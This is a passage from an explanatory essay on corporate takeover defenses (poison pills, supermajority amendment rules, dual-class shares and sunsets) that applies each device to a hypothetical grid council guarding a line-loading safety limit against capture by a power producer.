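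The Williams pill also had an unusually wide acting-in-concert clause, which decides when the stakes of several investors count as one. Without such a clause, four allies could each buy 14% and not trigger a pill set at 15%. Early pills counted investors together only if they had an express agreement. Lawyers later widened the clauses to catch "wolf packs", groups of funds that buy into the same company one after another while avoiding any agreement. Richards Layton's *Recent Developments Regarding Wolf Pack Provisions* (2020) noted that Delaware courts had not directly decided whether these wider clauses were valid, though they had accepted that a wolf pack could be a threat.

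Under the Williams clause, investors acted in concert if they knowingly moved in parallel towards a common goal of influencing control, took each other's conduct into account, and showed one further sign, such as attending the same meeting. The board decided whether these conditions were met. The clause also linked investors through third parties. Suppose a fund with 3% and another with 2% never speak, but each coordinates with an activist who owns 1%. The board could treat all three as one holder with 6% and dilute them. The company's own officers and directors were exempt.

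McCormick blocked the pill in February 2021. The directors had wanted to prevent activism while the share price was low, and to spare managers from distraction and short-term demands. She held that the law doesn't recognise a general worry about activists as a threat, or a worry about distraction and short-term demands when no actual activist is causing them. The directors also feared that someone might quietly acquire more than 5% of the shares during the ten days that federal law then allowed before disclosure. McCormick assumed that this concern was legitimate but held that the pill went much too far in addressing it.

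The Delaware Supreme Court (2021) affirmed the ruling for the reasons she had given. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation*, a page by one of the law firms that brought the case, counts the ruling as only the third time the Court of Chancery permanently blocked or cancelled a pill after a trial. On that count, most boards have had little to fear from the test in *Unocal*. Richards Layton's *The Delaware Court of Chancery Enjoins “Extreme, Unprecedented” Stockholder Rights Plan* (2021) saw no major shift in the law. Gordon reads the case as more important because it limits pills to stopping people from buying control, whether through a public offer or gradually, and bars their use in elections.

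The law on ordinary pills has changed little since. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature protected more deals with controlling shareholders from lawsuits, but it kept the courts' power to block takeover defenses. Anderson (2026) describes a rule that apparently lets a board refuse indefinitely to redeem its pill.

British rules, by contrast, bar managers from obstructing a bid without the shareholders' consent, so judges rarely have to decide whether directors are protecting themselves.

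### Limiting voting blocs on the grid council

The grid council has no shares to issue, but its members can apply the idea of a poison pill to votes. Suppose they decide that no bloc should have more than 15 of the 100 votes, three times what the average member holds. They could cap a larger bloc, so that only 15 of its votes count. Or they could dilute it by giving the other members two extra votes for each vote they hold, the same ratio as in the company with 100 shares. If every member votes, the two rules give the following results.

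| Votes the bloc holds | Its share under the cap | Its share under dilution |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 15% |
| 20 | 15.8% | 7.7% |
| 35 | 18.8% | 15.2% |
| 51 | 23.4% | 25.8% |
| 76 | 38.5% | 51.4% |

Under dilution, a bloc that goes from 15 votes to 16 falls to about 6% of the total, which discourages small steps. But the penalty shrinks as the bloc grows, and a producer would have a majority again at 76 votes, compared with 86 under the cap. A producer that bought 51 votes would need the support of at least 17 of the other 49 under dilution, or 18 under the cap. In the plain version of the council, it would need none.

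The deterrent is weaker than in a company, though. The buyer in the earlier example loses $62 as well as its votes. A power producer that takes over several small utilities to get their votes still owns the utilities after the cap reduces its influence, and it can try another approach.

The producer could also evade the limit by secretly controlling several members. If it controls four members with 13 votes each, it has 52 votes and wins every seat, and the limit of 15 votes per member never takes effect. Software that counts votes can enforce the limit without error, but it can't detect who owns or pays a member. The council would need its own acting-in-concert clause and someone to apply it.

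A clause as broad as the one at Williams would be dangerous here because it could turn a rule against capture into a way for council members to entrench themselves. The 80-vote coalition that wants the limit lowered to 85%, against the wishes of five council members, has met, exchanged load forecasts and agreed on candidates. If that makes it a single bloc, the cap reduces it to 15 votes and it loses to the remaining 20. Dilution would be less harsh, leaving the coalition with 57%, but a coalition of 70 would still lose.

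Kahan and Rock's objection to wide clauses has some force here. Investors who want the same thing aren't one controlling owner, and a pill that treats them as one mostly prevents them from talking to each other. A safer clause for the council would count members together only if they share an owner, have a contract about how to vote, or have taken payment for their votes. It would still allow open campaigning. But it would miss a small utility that votes with its main supplier because it fears losing its contract, and any clause broad enough to catch that utility would probably catch honest allies too.

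The members need a way to lift the cap on votes, since two utilities with nine votes each might merge for ordinary business reasons and end up with 18. But if five council members can grant an exemption, as a board can redeem a pill, the producer has a strong reason to target those five. They could already raise the limit on the lines to 95% by themselves, so the cap does nothing against a producer that has bribed them. They could also exempt their friends and enforce the cap against their rivals. Corporate boards have done something similar. A pill at the bookseller Barnes & Noble held other investors to 20% while leaving the founder's 30% stake alone, and a Delaware judge upheld it.

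If nobody could lift the cap, it would be something like the pills that Delaware judges rejected in 1998, and the merged utility could not escape it. The British approach suggests a compromise in which the other members vote on an exemption and the bloc that wants it abstains. The bloc's concealed allies would still vote, so this works only as well as the acting-in-concert clause does.

Someone outside the council could also review how it uses the cap, as Delaware judges review pills. Under the test in *Unocal*, the council would have to point to evidence of a real threat, such as the producer buying up members, and show that its response was proportionate. It couldn't treat the 80-vote coalition as a threat merely because it expected the coalition to vote the wrong way.

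But that last rule needs care. Judges let shareholders make their own mistakes because shareholders bear most of the cost. Grid council members vote on a limit that also protects households with no vote, and the producer would bear only 5% of the cost of a blackout. A reviewer should be able to count harm to those households as a threat, and the craigslist case suggests that the members should say so in the council's founding text instead of hoping the reviewer will infer it. The producer could still try to get a friendly reviewer appointed, so the council shouldn't make that appointment alone.

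## Supermajority votes and clauses that are hard to amend

A supermajority clause requires more than a simple majority to approve a particular decision, typically two-thirds or more of all shares. Unlike a staggered board or a poison pill, it can protect a text from being changed, which makes it the takeover defense closest to a rule for amending a safety specification. According to Karpoff and Wittry, supermajority clauses for mergers became popular in the 1960s, when managers feared "Saturday night specials", tender offers with deadlines so short that shareholders hurried to sell. Companies also use supermajority clauses to make it harder to dismiss directors or amend the charter and bylaws.

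### How a Delaware company changes its charter

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board starts a charter amendment by passing a resolution that sets out the change and declares it advisable, then puts it to a shareholder meeting. The amendment passes if a majority of all shares entitled to vote on it support it, so an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against. The company then files the new text with the state. If the resolution allows it, the board can abandon the amendment even after shareholders approve it, as long as the filing has not taken effect.

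Directors can therefore stop an amendment at the beginning and sometimes at the end, and shareholders can't start one. These rules protect an unpopular board as much as they protect a company facing a hostile bidder.

Some companies have several classes of shares, such as common shares and preferred shares, which usually receive dividends first. A class votes separately on an amendment that would change the number of shares the company may issue in that class, change their par value (a nominal value set in the charter), or alter the class's rights "so as to affect them adversely". If a company has 90 common shares and ten preferred shares, an amendment to halve the preferred dividend fails unless at least six preferred shares vote for it, even if all 90 common shares do.

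The vote required to amend a charter also depends on the subject of the amendment. Unless its charter expressly requires more, a company can change its name without a shareholder vote, and a listed company can change its number of authorised shares if more votes are cast for the change than against it.

### Why the clause must cover its own repeal

Under Delaware law, if a company's charter requires a larger vote than usual for some decision, only that same larger vote can alter or repeal the requirement. Without this rule, a simple majority could remove a clause that requires a two-thirds vote for mergers. A buyer with 51% of the shares and a friendly board could then delete the clause and approve the merger.

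Until 2000, California school bonds needed approval from two-thirds of local voters, but a simple majority of voters statewide could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. Proposition 39 passed that year with 53.4% of the vote and lowered the threshold to 55%.

The grid council could copy the Delaware procedure. The council would propose any change to the 90% limit, and members would have to approve it with two-thirds of all votes (67 of 100). Changing the procedure itself would require the same approval. A producer that had bribed five council members would still need 67 member votes.

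But the producer could instead reach two-thirds by adding friendly voters. If a simple majority can admit new members, a producer with 51 of 100 votes could admit friendly companies with 50 new votes between them. It would then control 101 of 150 votes, or 67.3%. The two-thirds requirement therefore has to cover every rule about who votes and how many votes each member holds.

### Which thresholds last

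In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) study which voting rules would survive if a group could vote to replace them, using California's two-thirds rule as one example. They call a rule self-stable if no alternative has enough supporters to replace it under the existing rule.

In their model, people choose a voting threshold before they know what proposals will come up, but they know how likely they are to favour change. Suppose six of ten voters are eager for change and each have a 99% chance of supporting any given proposal, while the other four are cautious and each have a 1% chance. Every voter wants to be on the winning side as often as possible.

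An eager voter can find the best threshold by considering each possible number of supporters. If exactly three people support a change, they are almost certainly three of the six eager voters, so each eager voter has slightly less than an even chance of being among them and would rather the change failed. If four people support it, the chance is about two in three. Eager voters therefore want a threshold of four votes, and by the same reasoning cautious voters want eight.

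Suppose the group starts with a simple-majority threshold of six votes. The six eager voters can lower the threshold to four. The four cautious voters can then raise it to eight, where it stays because the eager voters are two votes short of changing it. A threshold of seven would also last, since neither side has seven votes.

Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In another of the paper's examples, three of five voters want a threshold of two, one wants three and one wants four. If the threshold is three, the first three voters lower it to two. The other two then have enough votes to raise it back to three, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

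A group can protect its voting rule by requiring a separate, higher threshold to change it. Barberà and Jackson prove that a group is always stable if it makes ordinary decisions by simple majority and requires unanimity to change that rule. A two-thirds requirement is not always enough. If 11 voters in a group of 16 want to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions, they can, because they make up more than two-thirds of the group. A two-thirds requirement prevents changes to the ordinary threshold only if more than a third of the voters oppose lowering it and more than a third oppose raising it.

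So the grid council should set the threshold for changing its procedure by asking who might want to weaken it. If producers hold 40 votes and large factories that want cheap power hold 30, together they can meet a threshold of 67 but not one of 75. Requiring unanimity would let a producer with five votes veto every reform.

Barberà and Jackson set out to show which rules survive and don't claim that those rules are good. Their model also assumes that everyone votes and that voters care as much about passing a change they like as about stopping one they dislike. The second assumption is strange when the change might cause a blackout.

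### What low turnout does to a threshold

If a rule requires a fraction *t* of all eligible votes, and voters cast only a fraction *r* of them, a proposal needs *t*/*r* of the votes cast. With a two-thirds rule and 70% turnout, it needs 0.667 / 0.70, or about 95%. Opponents can then block it with just over 3.3% of all eligible votes. If turnout falls below two-thirds, even a unanimous vote fails.

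For a bar of 67 votes on the grid council, the figures are as follows.

| Votes cast | Share that must be in favour | Votes against that are enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 34 |
| 90 | 74.4% | 24 |
| 80 | 83.8% | 14 |
| 70 | 95.7% | 4 |
| 60 | Cannot pass | 0 |

If only 70 votes are cast, a single member of average size, with five votes, can block any change. This would make it hard to lower the limit to 85% after the hotter summers. The coalition that wants the lower limit has 80 votes, but if members with 14 of them don't vote, the proposal fails with 66 in favour and none against. The producer could also pay members to stay away, which works as well as paying them to vote no and is easier to deny.

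In May 2016 the oil refiner Phillips 66 asked its shareholders to approve a charter amendment that the board supported. More than 98% of the votes cast were in favour, but the amendment failed because the charter required 80% of all shares. *Frozen Charters* (Hirst, 2016) opens with this case and traces such failures to a change in the rules for brokers. Many investors hold shares through a broker and never say how to vote them. These investors held 16% of the shares at Phillips 66, compared with an average of about 10%. Brokers used to vote such shares themselves on many proposals, generally as management recommended.

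In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange stopped brokers from voting on charter and bylaw amendments without instructions from the shares' owners. Cooley's *NYSE Changes Policy Regarding Broker Voting of Uninstructed Shares* explains that the change covered even proposals to remove a supermajority clause. The exchange wanted to keep people with no economic stake in a company from influencing the result. *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026) describes discretionary voting by brokers as now effectively banned on most matters.

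Over the next three years, 63 charter amendments failed despite support from at least 90% of the votes cast. Hirst calculates that 54 of them would have passed under the old rule if shareholders had voted in the same proportions. He estimates that between 13% and 15% of American corporations can no longer amend some part of their charters. Hirst isn't a neutral observer, because he had helped run a Harvard project whose clients pressed for many of these amendments, including the one at Phillips 66, but the failed votes are a matter of record.

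Under the old arrangement, brokers normally sided with management, so an 80% clause was much easier to satisfy for a change that managers wanted. Hirst favours letting brokers split uninstructed shares in the same proportion as other shareholders' votes. If the grid council treated every absent vote this way, the result would be the same as counting only the votes cast. If members cast 60 votes, 40 would be enough to raise the limit to 95%.

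A company can't make hundreds of thousands of small investors vote. The grid council has only 20 members, so it could make voting a condition of membership and fine members that don't vote. It could then keep requiring 67 of all votes without letting absent members decide the outcome.

### How common these clauses are, and whether they work

The figures on how many companies use these clauses are poor. The database that most researchers rely on changed its counting method in 2007, and Karpoff and Wittry compared its numbers with corrected ones that other researchers compiled by checking companies' own documents.

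| Large companies with | Database, 2006 | Database, 2007 | Corrected, 2007 | Database, 2016 | Corrected, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority vote for mergers | 14.6% | 32.2% | 34.9% | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| Limits on amending the charter | 3.0% | 86.7% | 56.8% | 98.1% | 52.4% |
| Limits on shareholders amending bylaws | 22.4% | 85.0% | 43.2% | 89.5% | 38.8% |

Corrected figures suggest that about half of large companies limit charter amendments. The original database shows these limits going from rare to nearly universal in one year. Any study that used the uncorrected data to link the limits to company value may partly have measured a change in how the database counted them.

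There is better evidence that supermajority merger votes deter takeovers than that limits on amendments do. Companies that expect a bid are more likely to adopt defenses, which can hide any deterrent effect. Karpoff, Schonlau and Wehrly tried to correct for this in a 2022 study that the survey describes. In their strictest tests, only four of 24 provisions consistently made an acquisition less likely. These included supermajority votes for mergers but not limits on amending the charter or bylaws. This makes sense, because a bidder that has bought 60% of the shares and replaced the board still can't complete a merger if the charter requires a 67% vote.

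Studies disagree about whether supermajority clauses raise or lower a company's value. Linn and McConnell found in 1983 that share prices rose when companies adopted a group of defenses that included these clauses, but Jarrell and Poulsen found in 1987 that prices fell when companies proposed supermajority clauses. Cremers, Masconale and Sepe argue that defenses requiring shareholders' approval, including supermajority clauses, tend to raise value, while those a board can adopt alone tend to lower it. Shareholders presumably approve a defense more often when it suits their company, so the difference may come less from the approval itself than from the kind of company whose shareholders grant it.

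### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

The threshold for removing a protection can differ from the threshold for adopting it. A Delaware law creates a similar difference through delay instead of votes. According to Perkins Coie, an investor who acquires 15% of a company without the board's prior approval generally can't merge with it for three years. This protection normally applies from the start. Shareholders can give it up by a majority of all shares, but the decision takes effect only after 12 months. The opt-out also doesn't apply to an investor who had already crossed 15%, so a raider can't buy a stake and then vote to remove the protection for its own benefit.

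The grid council could let 51 of all 100 votes tighten the limit and require 67 to loosen it. The argument is that wrongly loosening the limit costs more than wrongly keeping it. Suppose the producer claims that better forecasts have removed the added risk of running at 95%. Loosening the limit would gain the region $10 million a year if the producer is right and lose it $50 million a year if the producer is wrong. If *q* is the probability that the producer is right, loosening is worthwhile only if 10*q* > 50(1 − *q*), so *q* must be above 5/6, or about 83%. Requiring more votes is a crude way to make a group ask for stronger evidence before it takes the riskier step, since a share of votes isn't a degree of confidence. A limit that is too strict is also easier to correct, because the producer can sell more power next year, whereas nobody can undo a blackout.

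The members should be able to propose a tighter limit themselves. Under the Delaware procedure, the five council members who refuse to consider 85% could keep it from coming to a vote, and the coalition's 80 votes would be useless. A petition from members with, say, 20 votes could bring it to a vote anyway.

One objection is that limits would only go down. A narrow majority could lower the limit to 85% after one bad summer and to 80% after the next, and 66 votes would not be enough to restore it. Some members might also profit from lower limits. A company with a power station near the city would sell more if the lines bringing cheaper power from far away carried less, so capture can also make rules stricter.

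A stricter limit isn't always safer, either. Suppose a town needs 900 megawatts on a hot evening, through a line rated at 1,000. With a 90% limit, the controller can supply all of it. With an 85% limit, the verifier stops the controller at 850, and the operator has to cut off customers who use 50 megawatts, which is dangerous if they include a hospital.

A sunset, a date on which a measure lapses unless members renew it, would deal with much of this. Fifty-one votes could lower the limit for one year, but it would take 67 to keep it there. If members could not reach 67, the limit would return to 90% without another vote. The rules would also have to bar members from passing the same temporary measure again every year.

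It can also be hard to tell whether a change tightens or loosens a rule. Delaware's separate class votes depend on a similar question, whether an amendment affects a class "adversely", which shareholders can dispute in court. A machine-checked rule could use a stricter test, in which a change counts as tightening only if the old version already permitted every action the new one permits. Any other change needs 67 votes.

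Lowering the limit from 90% to 85% passes this test. A seasonal limit of 85% in summer and 95% in winter fails because it would permit winter loads that the old rule blocked. Raising a line's official rating from 1,000 to 1,060 megawatts also fails, because the limit stays at 90% but the line can carry 954 megawatts instead of 900.

A better world model would usually fail this test too. Its predictions will be higher than the old ones on some lines and lower on others, so the verifier will permit some actions it used to block, even if the grid as a whole becomes safer. Somebody would have to show that the new model never permits anything the old one blocked, in any state of the grid, and that will rarely be true of a real improvement. The council would therefore need 67 votes for most honest updates to the model, which is a drawback if the weather is changing quickly.

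The members could split mixed proposals and vote on each part separately, requiring 51 votes for the summer cut and 67 for the winter increase. That would stop a producer from hiding a looser rule inside a popular package. It would also prevent some reasonable bargains. A producer that would have accepted 85% in summer in return for 95% in winter has no reason to support the summer cut if it expects the winter increase to fail.

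## Dual-class shares: giving chosen holders more votes than their stake

A company with dual-class shares issues two kinds of share that earn the same profits, but one carries more votes, usually ten times as many. Founders and other insiders keep the high-vote shares and sell the others to the public. An outsider could then buy every share on the stock exchange and still lose every election, so the insiders hardly need a poison pill or a staggered board.

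SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, used dual-class shares in June 2026 for the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Musk has a claim to about 42% of the company's profits and controls more than 80% of its votes. It also finds that the proportion of newly listed American companies with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Most of the growth came from technology companies backed by venture capital.

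An American company first authorised non-voting common shares in 1898. Critics objected, and by 1926 the New York Stock Exchange refused to list them. It stopped insisting on one vote per share in 1986, when many companies wanted protection from hostile takeovers. Since 1994 the exchanges have let companies go public with unequal votes but have barred listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes. Founders therefore have to choose the structure before they sell shares to the public.

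### How a small stake keeps control

Suppose insiders own a fraction *x* of a company's shares, and their shares carry *v* votes each while all other shares carry one. The insiders have a majority of the votes if *vx* > 1 − *x*, which means *x* > 1/(*v* + 1). At ten votes a share, they need just over 1/11 of the company, or about 9.1%. At 20 votes, they need about 4.8%.

Many shareholders don't vote, so a founder can often control a company with less than half of the votes. An interview with the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance puts effective control at perhaps 30% of the votes. A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, while all others carry one, reaches that level with only 4.1% of the company.

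A founder's control can grow without the founder buying anything, because high-vote shares commonly turn into ordinary ones when their owner sells them. Suppose a founder and an early investor each own ten shares with ten votes a share, and the public owns 80 ordinary shares with one vote each. The founder has 100 of 280 votes, or 36%. If the investor sells and those ten shares become ordinary, the founder has 100 of 190 votes, or 53%.

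Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, used companies' governing documents to work out how many shares controllers could sell without losing control. Over 80% of controllers at dual-class companies could keep a guaranteed majority of the votes with less than 10% of the shares, though many still owned far more.

Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, needed at least 12.8% of the company to keep a majority of the votes. He would have needed only 9.1% if he had held all the ten-vote shares, but presumably other people held some too. In 2016 Zuckerberg's own votes carried a plan for Facebook to issue new shares without votes. He could have sold the new shares and kept his old ones, which would have cut the stake he needed to about 4.3%. A shareholder sued, and in September 2017 Facebook dropped the plan for the time being.

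After Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, went public in 2017, its two founders owned about 18% each. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that the founders could sell down to 1.4% each and still control the company. The offering documents did not mention this.

### Protecting a founder's plans and a founder's mistakes

The usual argument for dual-class shares is that founders know things about their projects that investors can't easily check. A project that will take ten years to pay off may look like waste after three, so ordinary shareholders might sell the company or replace the founder too early. When Musk asked for more votes at Tesla, which has only one class of share, he said he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" there if shareholders could then oust him.

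Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, also argue that founders put in more work at the start if they can't be dismissed. Much of a founder's work is worth little outside the company, and once it is done, shareholders have a reason to dismiss a founder who takes too much for himself. A founder who expects this will work less.

The drawback in the model is that the founder diverts a growing fraction of the company's cash to private purposes. After *t* years the fraction is φ(1 − e^(−τ*t*)), where φ is the ceiling and τ sets how quickly the founder becomes entrenched. Suppose secure control makes the founder work hard enough to raise cash flow by 25%. Outside shareholders are better off until the founder takes 20%, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. With a ceiling of 30% and τ at 0.15, that happens after about seven years. The share price loses its advantage sooner,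 because investors anticipate the later diversion.

Bebchuk and Kastiel object that dual-class shares can remove the usual restraints on people who run companies. Managers of a company with many small owners can lose their jobs in a takeover. A majority owner can't be forced out this way but bears most of any loss. A founder with a small stake and most of the votes can't be forced out either, and bears only a small part of any loss.

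Suppose a founder can personally gain $10 million from a decision that harms the company, such as having it overpay for a relative's business. A founder who owns 40% of the company bears 40% of the loss, so the founder comes out ahead only if the company loses less than $25 million. The table shows what happens as the founder sells shares that carry ten votes each but become ordinary shares when sold.

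| Founder's stake | Founder's votes | Largest company loss at which the decision still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87% | $25 million |
| 30% | 81% | $33 million |
| 20% | 71% | $50 million |
| 10% | 53% | $100 million |

Each time the founder sells shares, they become more willing to harm the company for private gain, but they keep control. The largest company loss they will accept equals their private gain divided by their stake, so it rises faster as the stake shrinks.

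Evidence from a small sample suggests that dual-class shares mainly stop outside buyers and don't otherwise make chief executives safer in their jobs. Adams and Ferreira describe a 2025 study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman, who matched each of 79 dual-class companies backed by venture capital with two similar single-class ones. The median time from IPO to the chief executive's departure was 5.6 years at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. Takeovers explained the whole gap. Buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies and 16% of the dual-class ones, while chief executives were replaced without a sale at similar rates in both groups (7.0% and 7.6% a year). Even after stepping down as chief executive, a founder can keep the extra votes.

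### How the effect on value changes with age

Masulis, Wang and Xie published the best-known evidence of harm in 2009. As Adams and Ferreira recount, they studied 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003, whose insiders held on average 67% of the votes and 39% of the rights to profits. As the ratio of insiders' voting share to their profit share rose, investors put a lower value on each extra dollar of the company's cash, apparently expecting insiders to waste some of it. Chief executives also earned more, share prices reacted worse to acquisition announcements, and large investments added less value.

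Adams and Ferreira point out that the ratio of insiders' votes to their stake goes up both when they have more votes and when they own less of the company, so the harm may come from the small stake alone. Masulis and colleagues also did not try to correct for companies choosing their own share structure, because they thought no credible method was available.

*The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) later examined how the effect changes over a company's life, using American IPOs from 1980 to 2019. According to Adams and Ferreira, the study matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry, of similar size and profitability, that listed within two years of them. At the end of the IPO year, average Tobin's q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the matched companies. The dual-class companies kept a premium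 through year six, then had a discount of about 0.2 in Tobin's q from year seven.

Only companies with founder-managers younger than 49 had the early premium. Over the first eight years, insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34%, and the gap between their share of the votes and their stake widened from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap had widened. This fits the arithmetic of a founder who sells shares over time, and suggests that a company's age matters partly because insiders in older companies have had more time to sell.

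Kim and Michaely found a similar result among 920 dual-class companies in *Sticking around Too Long?* (2019). Young ones traded at about a 9% premium, while older ones lost value and became less innovative than single-class companies. The 2026 paper by Kim, Levit and Michaely replaces that one and uses a stronger method, comparing companies that switched from one share class to two with companies that kept one, before and after the switch. The switching companies' Tobin's q rose by 0.21 relative to the others in the year of the switch and stayed higher for about five years, but the gain was gone by year ten. The two groups had moved in parallel before the switch, which makes it less likely that the switching companies were already improving. A founder could still have timed the switch using private knowledge of good years ahead.

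The new paper reverses the 2019 finding on innovation. After companies switched, other inventors cited their patents more often, and the increase lasted. So the founders' extra effort seems to continue while their control becomes more costly, as the model predicts. Investors also appear to distinguish between young and old companies. Share prices rose about 2.9% when companies listed for 12 years or less announced a second class of shares, and the reaction was 3.5 percentage points worse at older ones.

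Dual-class companies made up half of the Belgian stock market's value in 1930. The exchange tried to shame them by printing asterisks next to their names, and parliament abolished the structure in 1934. Moortgat and colleagues found in 2025 that shares in companies that had unequal votes from the beginning did not react to the asterisks and fell slightly on abolition. Shares in companies that had adopted unequal votes later fell sharply at the asterisks and rose on abolition. Adams and Ferreira caution that many share prices move together around a new law, and the Belgian study doesn't correct for this.

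These studies disagree about how the market values dual-class companies when they go public. A study of IPOs from 1990 to 1998 found that they sold at a discount from the first day, perhaps because fewer of them were technology companies led by founders. The evidence is stronger that any advantage the structure has wears off, but nobody has yet measured convincingly how much of that comes from the votes and how much from the founder who holds them.

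### Sunsets and how holders get round them

A sunset clause in the charter automatically converts high-vote shares into ordinary ones. A time-based sunset does so on a fixed date, for instance ten years after the IPO. An ownership-based sunset takes effect when the holder's stake falls below a set level. Other sunsets take effect when the founder dies, becomes incapacitated or leaves the company. Many charters convert only the shares that a holder sells, so the holder's remaining high-vote shares keep their extra votes.

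The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American investors, wants companies to limit dual-class structures to seven years or less, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Dual Class Share Structures* (2022). Cremers and colleagues also favour time limits, but of at least seven years. For shares that gain votes the longer someone holds them, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Sunset Clauses Can Soften the Negative Effects of Tenure-Based Shareholder Voting* (2025) favours ownership-based limits, under which control declines with the holder's economic stake.

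Founders have mostly accepted limits they can control. Kim and Michaely found that two-thirds of dual-class companies had some kind of sunset provision, but most of these depended on the holder selling or transferring shares, which a founder can choose not to do. A 2022 study by Aggarwal and colleagues found that founder-controlled companies were much less likely than others to accept limits based on time or ownership.

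Few dual-class companies return to equal votes. Only 15% of those that went public between 1994 and 2015 had done so by the end of Kim and Michaely's data. Cremers and colleagues found that about 18% did so within nine years of the IPO, most often in years four to six. These counts include companies that gave up the structure voluntarily, so sunsets have taken effect even less often. Shareholders can't do much to speed this up. Minerva Analytics' *Minerva DCSS Briefing Selected Highlights* (2025) notes that shareholder proposals to end unequal votes consistently fail, which is inevitable when the founder has 53% of the votes and opposes them.

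A holder who is about to lose extra votes can propose a charter amendment that postpones the loss, and then vote for it. Delaware judges have applied a strict test to such extensions, requiring the controlling shareholder to prove that the process and the result were fair. They apply a lenient test if the controller agreed from the start that the change needed the approval of both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders. A judge found that the advertising-technology company Trade Desk had met this condition and let its extension stand. *Extending dual-class stock* doubts that either test is practical and proposes that the original charter state when an extension is allowed, so that investors know before they buy.

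Kim and colleagues object to sunsets, arguing that a founder who will lose control in seven years has less reason to work hard now. When companies returned to equal votes, the value of those without a sunset fell at first, while the value of those with one didn't change. The researchers take this as a sign that founders with a sunset had been putting in less effort all along. Founders who accept a sunset may also differ in other ways, such as needing investors' money more.

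### Weighted votes on the grid council

The grid council could copy this device by giving extra votes to members it trusts to care about safety. Suppose two of the 20 members are engineering institutes with five votes each, and the members agree to count each of those ten votes several times. Loosening the 90% limit still requires two-thirds of all votes. The table shows how many of the other 90 votes, including its own, the power producer would need.

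| Weight of each institute vote | Institutes' share of all votes | Other votes needed if the institutes oppose 95% | Other votes needed if the producer has captured both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 67 | 57 |
| 5 | 36% | Cannot pass | 44 |
| 10 | 53% | Cannot pass | 27 |

At a weight of five, the producer can't loosen the limit even if it buys every ordinary member. But once it has captured the two institutes, it needs 13 fewer votes from the others than it would if all votes counted equally. At a weight of ten, the institutes could also fill the whole council alone. Weighted votes let the producer win over two institutes in place of many ordinary members, and an institute that depends on a few research grants may be cheaper to influence than a large utility.

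A founder who wrecks a company loses money on their own shares, but the institutes own nothing that falls in value when the limit is too loose. The members would have to give them another reason to vote well, such as a deposit they lose after a blackout. Suppose the $60 million a year in added risk comes from a 1% annual chance of a blackout that would cost $6 billion. The producer gains $7 million a year from the higher limit and could offer the institutes nearly all of it. With a 1% chance of losing their deposits, the two institutes would have to put up $700 million between them to outweigh that offer, and no engineering institute has that much money.

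Reputation is cheaper but weak, because blackouts are rare and usually have several causes, so an institute could vote for 95% and escape blame for years. Council members need an enforceable duty to the whole region, and that duty could also cover the institutes. The members could also choose institutes whose staff care about safety for its own sake. Kim and colleagues note that control costs other shareholders less when a founder's private benefit comes from "altruistic preferences". Newspaper companies have long made a similar argument, defending unequal votes as a way to preserve journalistic integrity. But the members can't be sure what the people they appoint care about, and those people will eventually retire and hand the votes to others.

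It would probably be better to give the extra votes to members that a blackout would hurt. A member that bears more than about 12% of the cost of blackouts would lose over $7 million a year from the higher limit, more than the producer could afford to pay it. A hospital group that bears 15% would lose $9 million. The group's share of the cost works much like a shareholder's stake, and it can shrink while the group keeps its votes, as when a founder sells shares but keeps control. If the hospitals install their own generators and their share drops to 3%, or $1.8 million a year, a payment of $2 million would be enough to buy their votes.

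Founding members are a poorer choice for the same reason. A utility that helped write the rule may later close its power stations or sell itself to the producer, and it would keep its extra votes even if its interests had changed.

The council's version of an ownership-based sunset would end a member's extra votes when its exposure to blackouts fell below a set level. Someone would have to measure that exposure, which is harder than counting shares. A member should also lose its extra votes if it is sold or signs a large contract with the producer.

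A fixed end date is simpler, but it also has drawbacks here. An institute will hesitate to spend years building a detailed model of this particular grid if the members can take its votes away once the model is finished. The producer could also end the protection at that date with only 31 votes, if the institutes can't vote on their own renewal and renewal takes two-thirds of the other 90 votes. The members could instead let the extra votes continue unless a majority of the other votes ends them. The producer would then need 46 votes, but so would members trying to remove an institute that the producer had already captured.

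## Do takeover defenses entrench incumbents? The evidence across devices

Studies of individual defenses have mostly left economists in disagreement, so they have also counted how many defenses each company has and looked for events that strengthened or weakened many companies' defenses at once. There are two competing explanations for what they found.

### What each hypothesis predicts

According to the managerial entrenchment hypothesis, defenses mainly help managers keep their jobs and privileges at shareholders' expense. The hypothesis follows from Manne's argument that the threat of takeover keeps managers careful. If it is right, a company's value should fall when it adopts a defense and rise when it drops one. Protected managers should also spend more on things that suit them, such as overpriced acquisitions.

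The shareholders' interest hypothesis instead predicts that takeover defenses raise a company's value. Karpoff and Wittry describe three ways this could happen. A defense could help the board hold out for a better price, or protect long-term projects that impatient investors undervalue. It could also make the company's promises to suppliers, customers and employees more credible, an idea economists call the bonding hypothesis.

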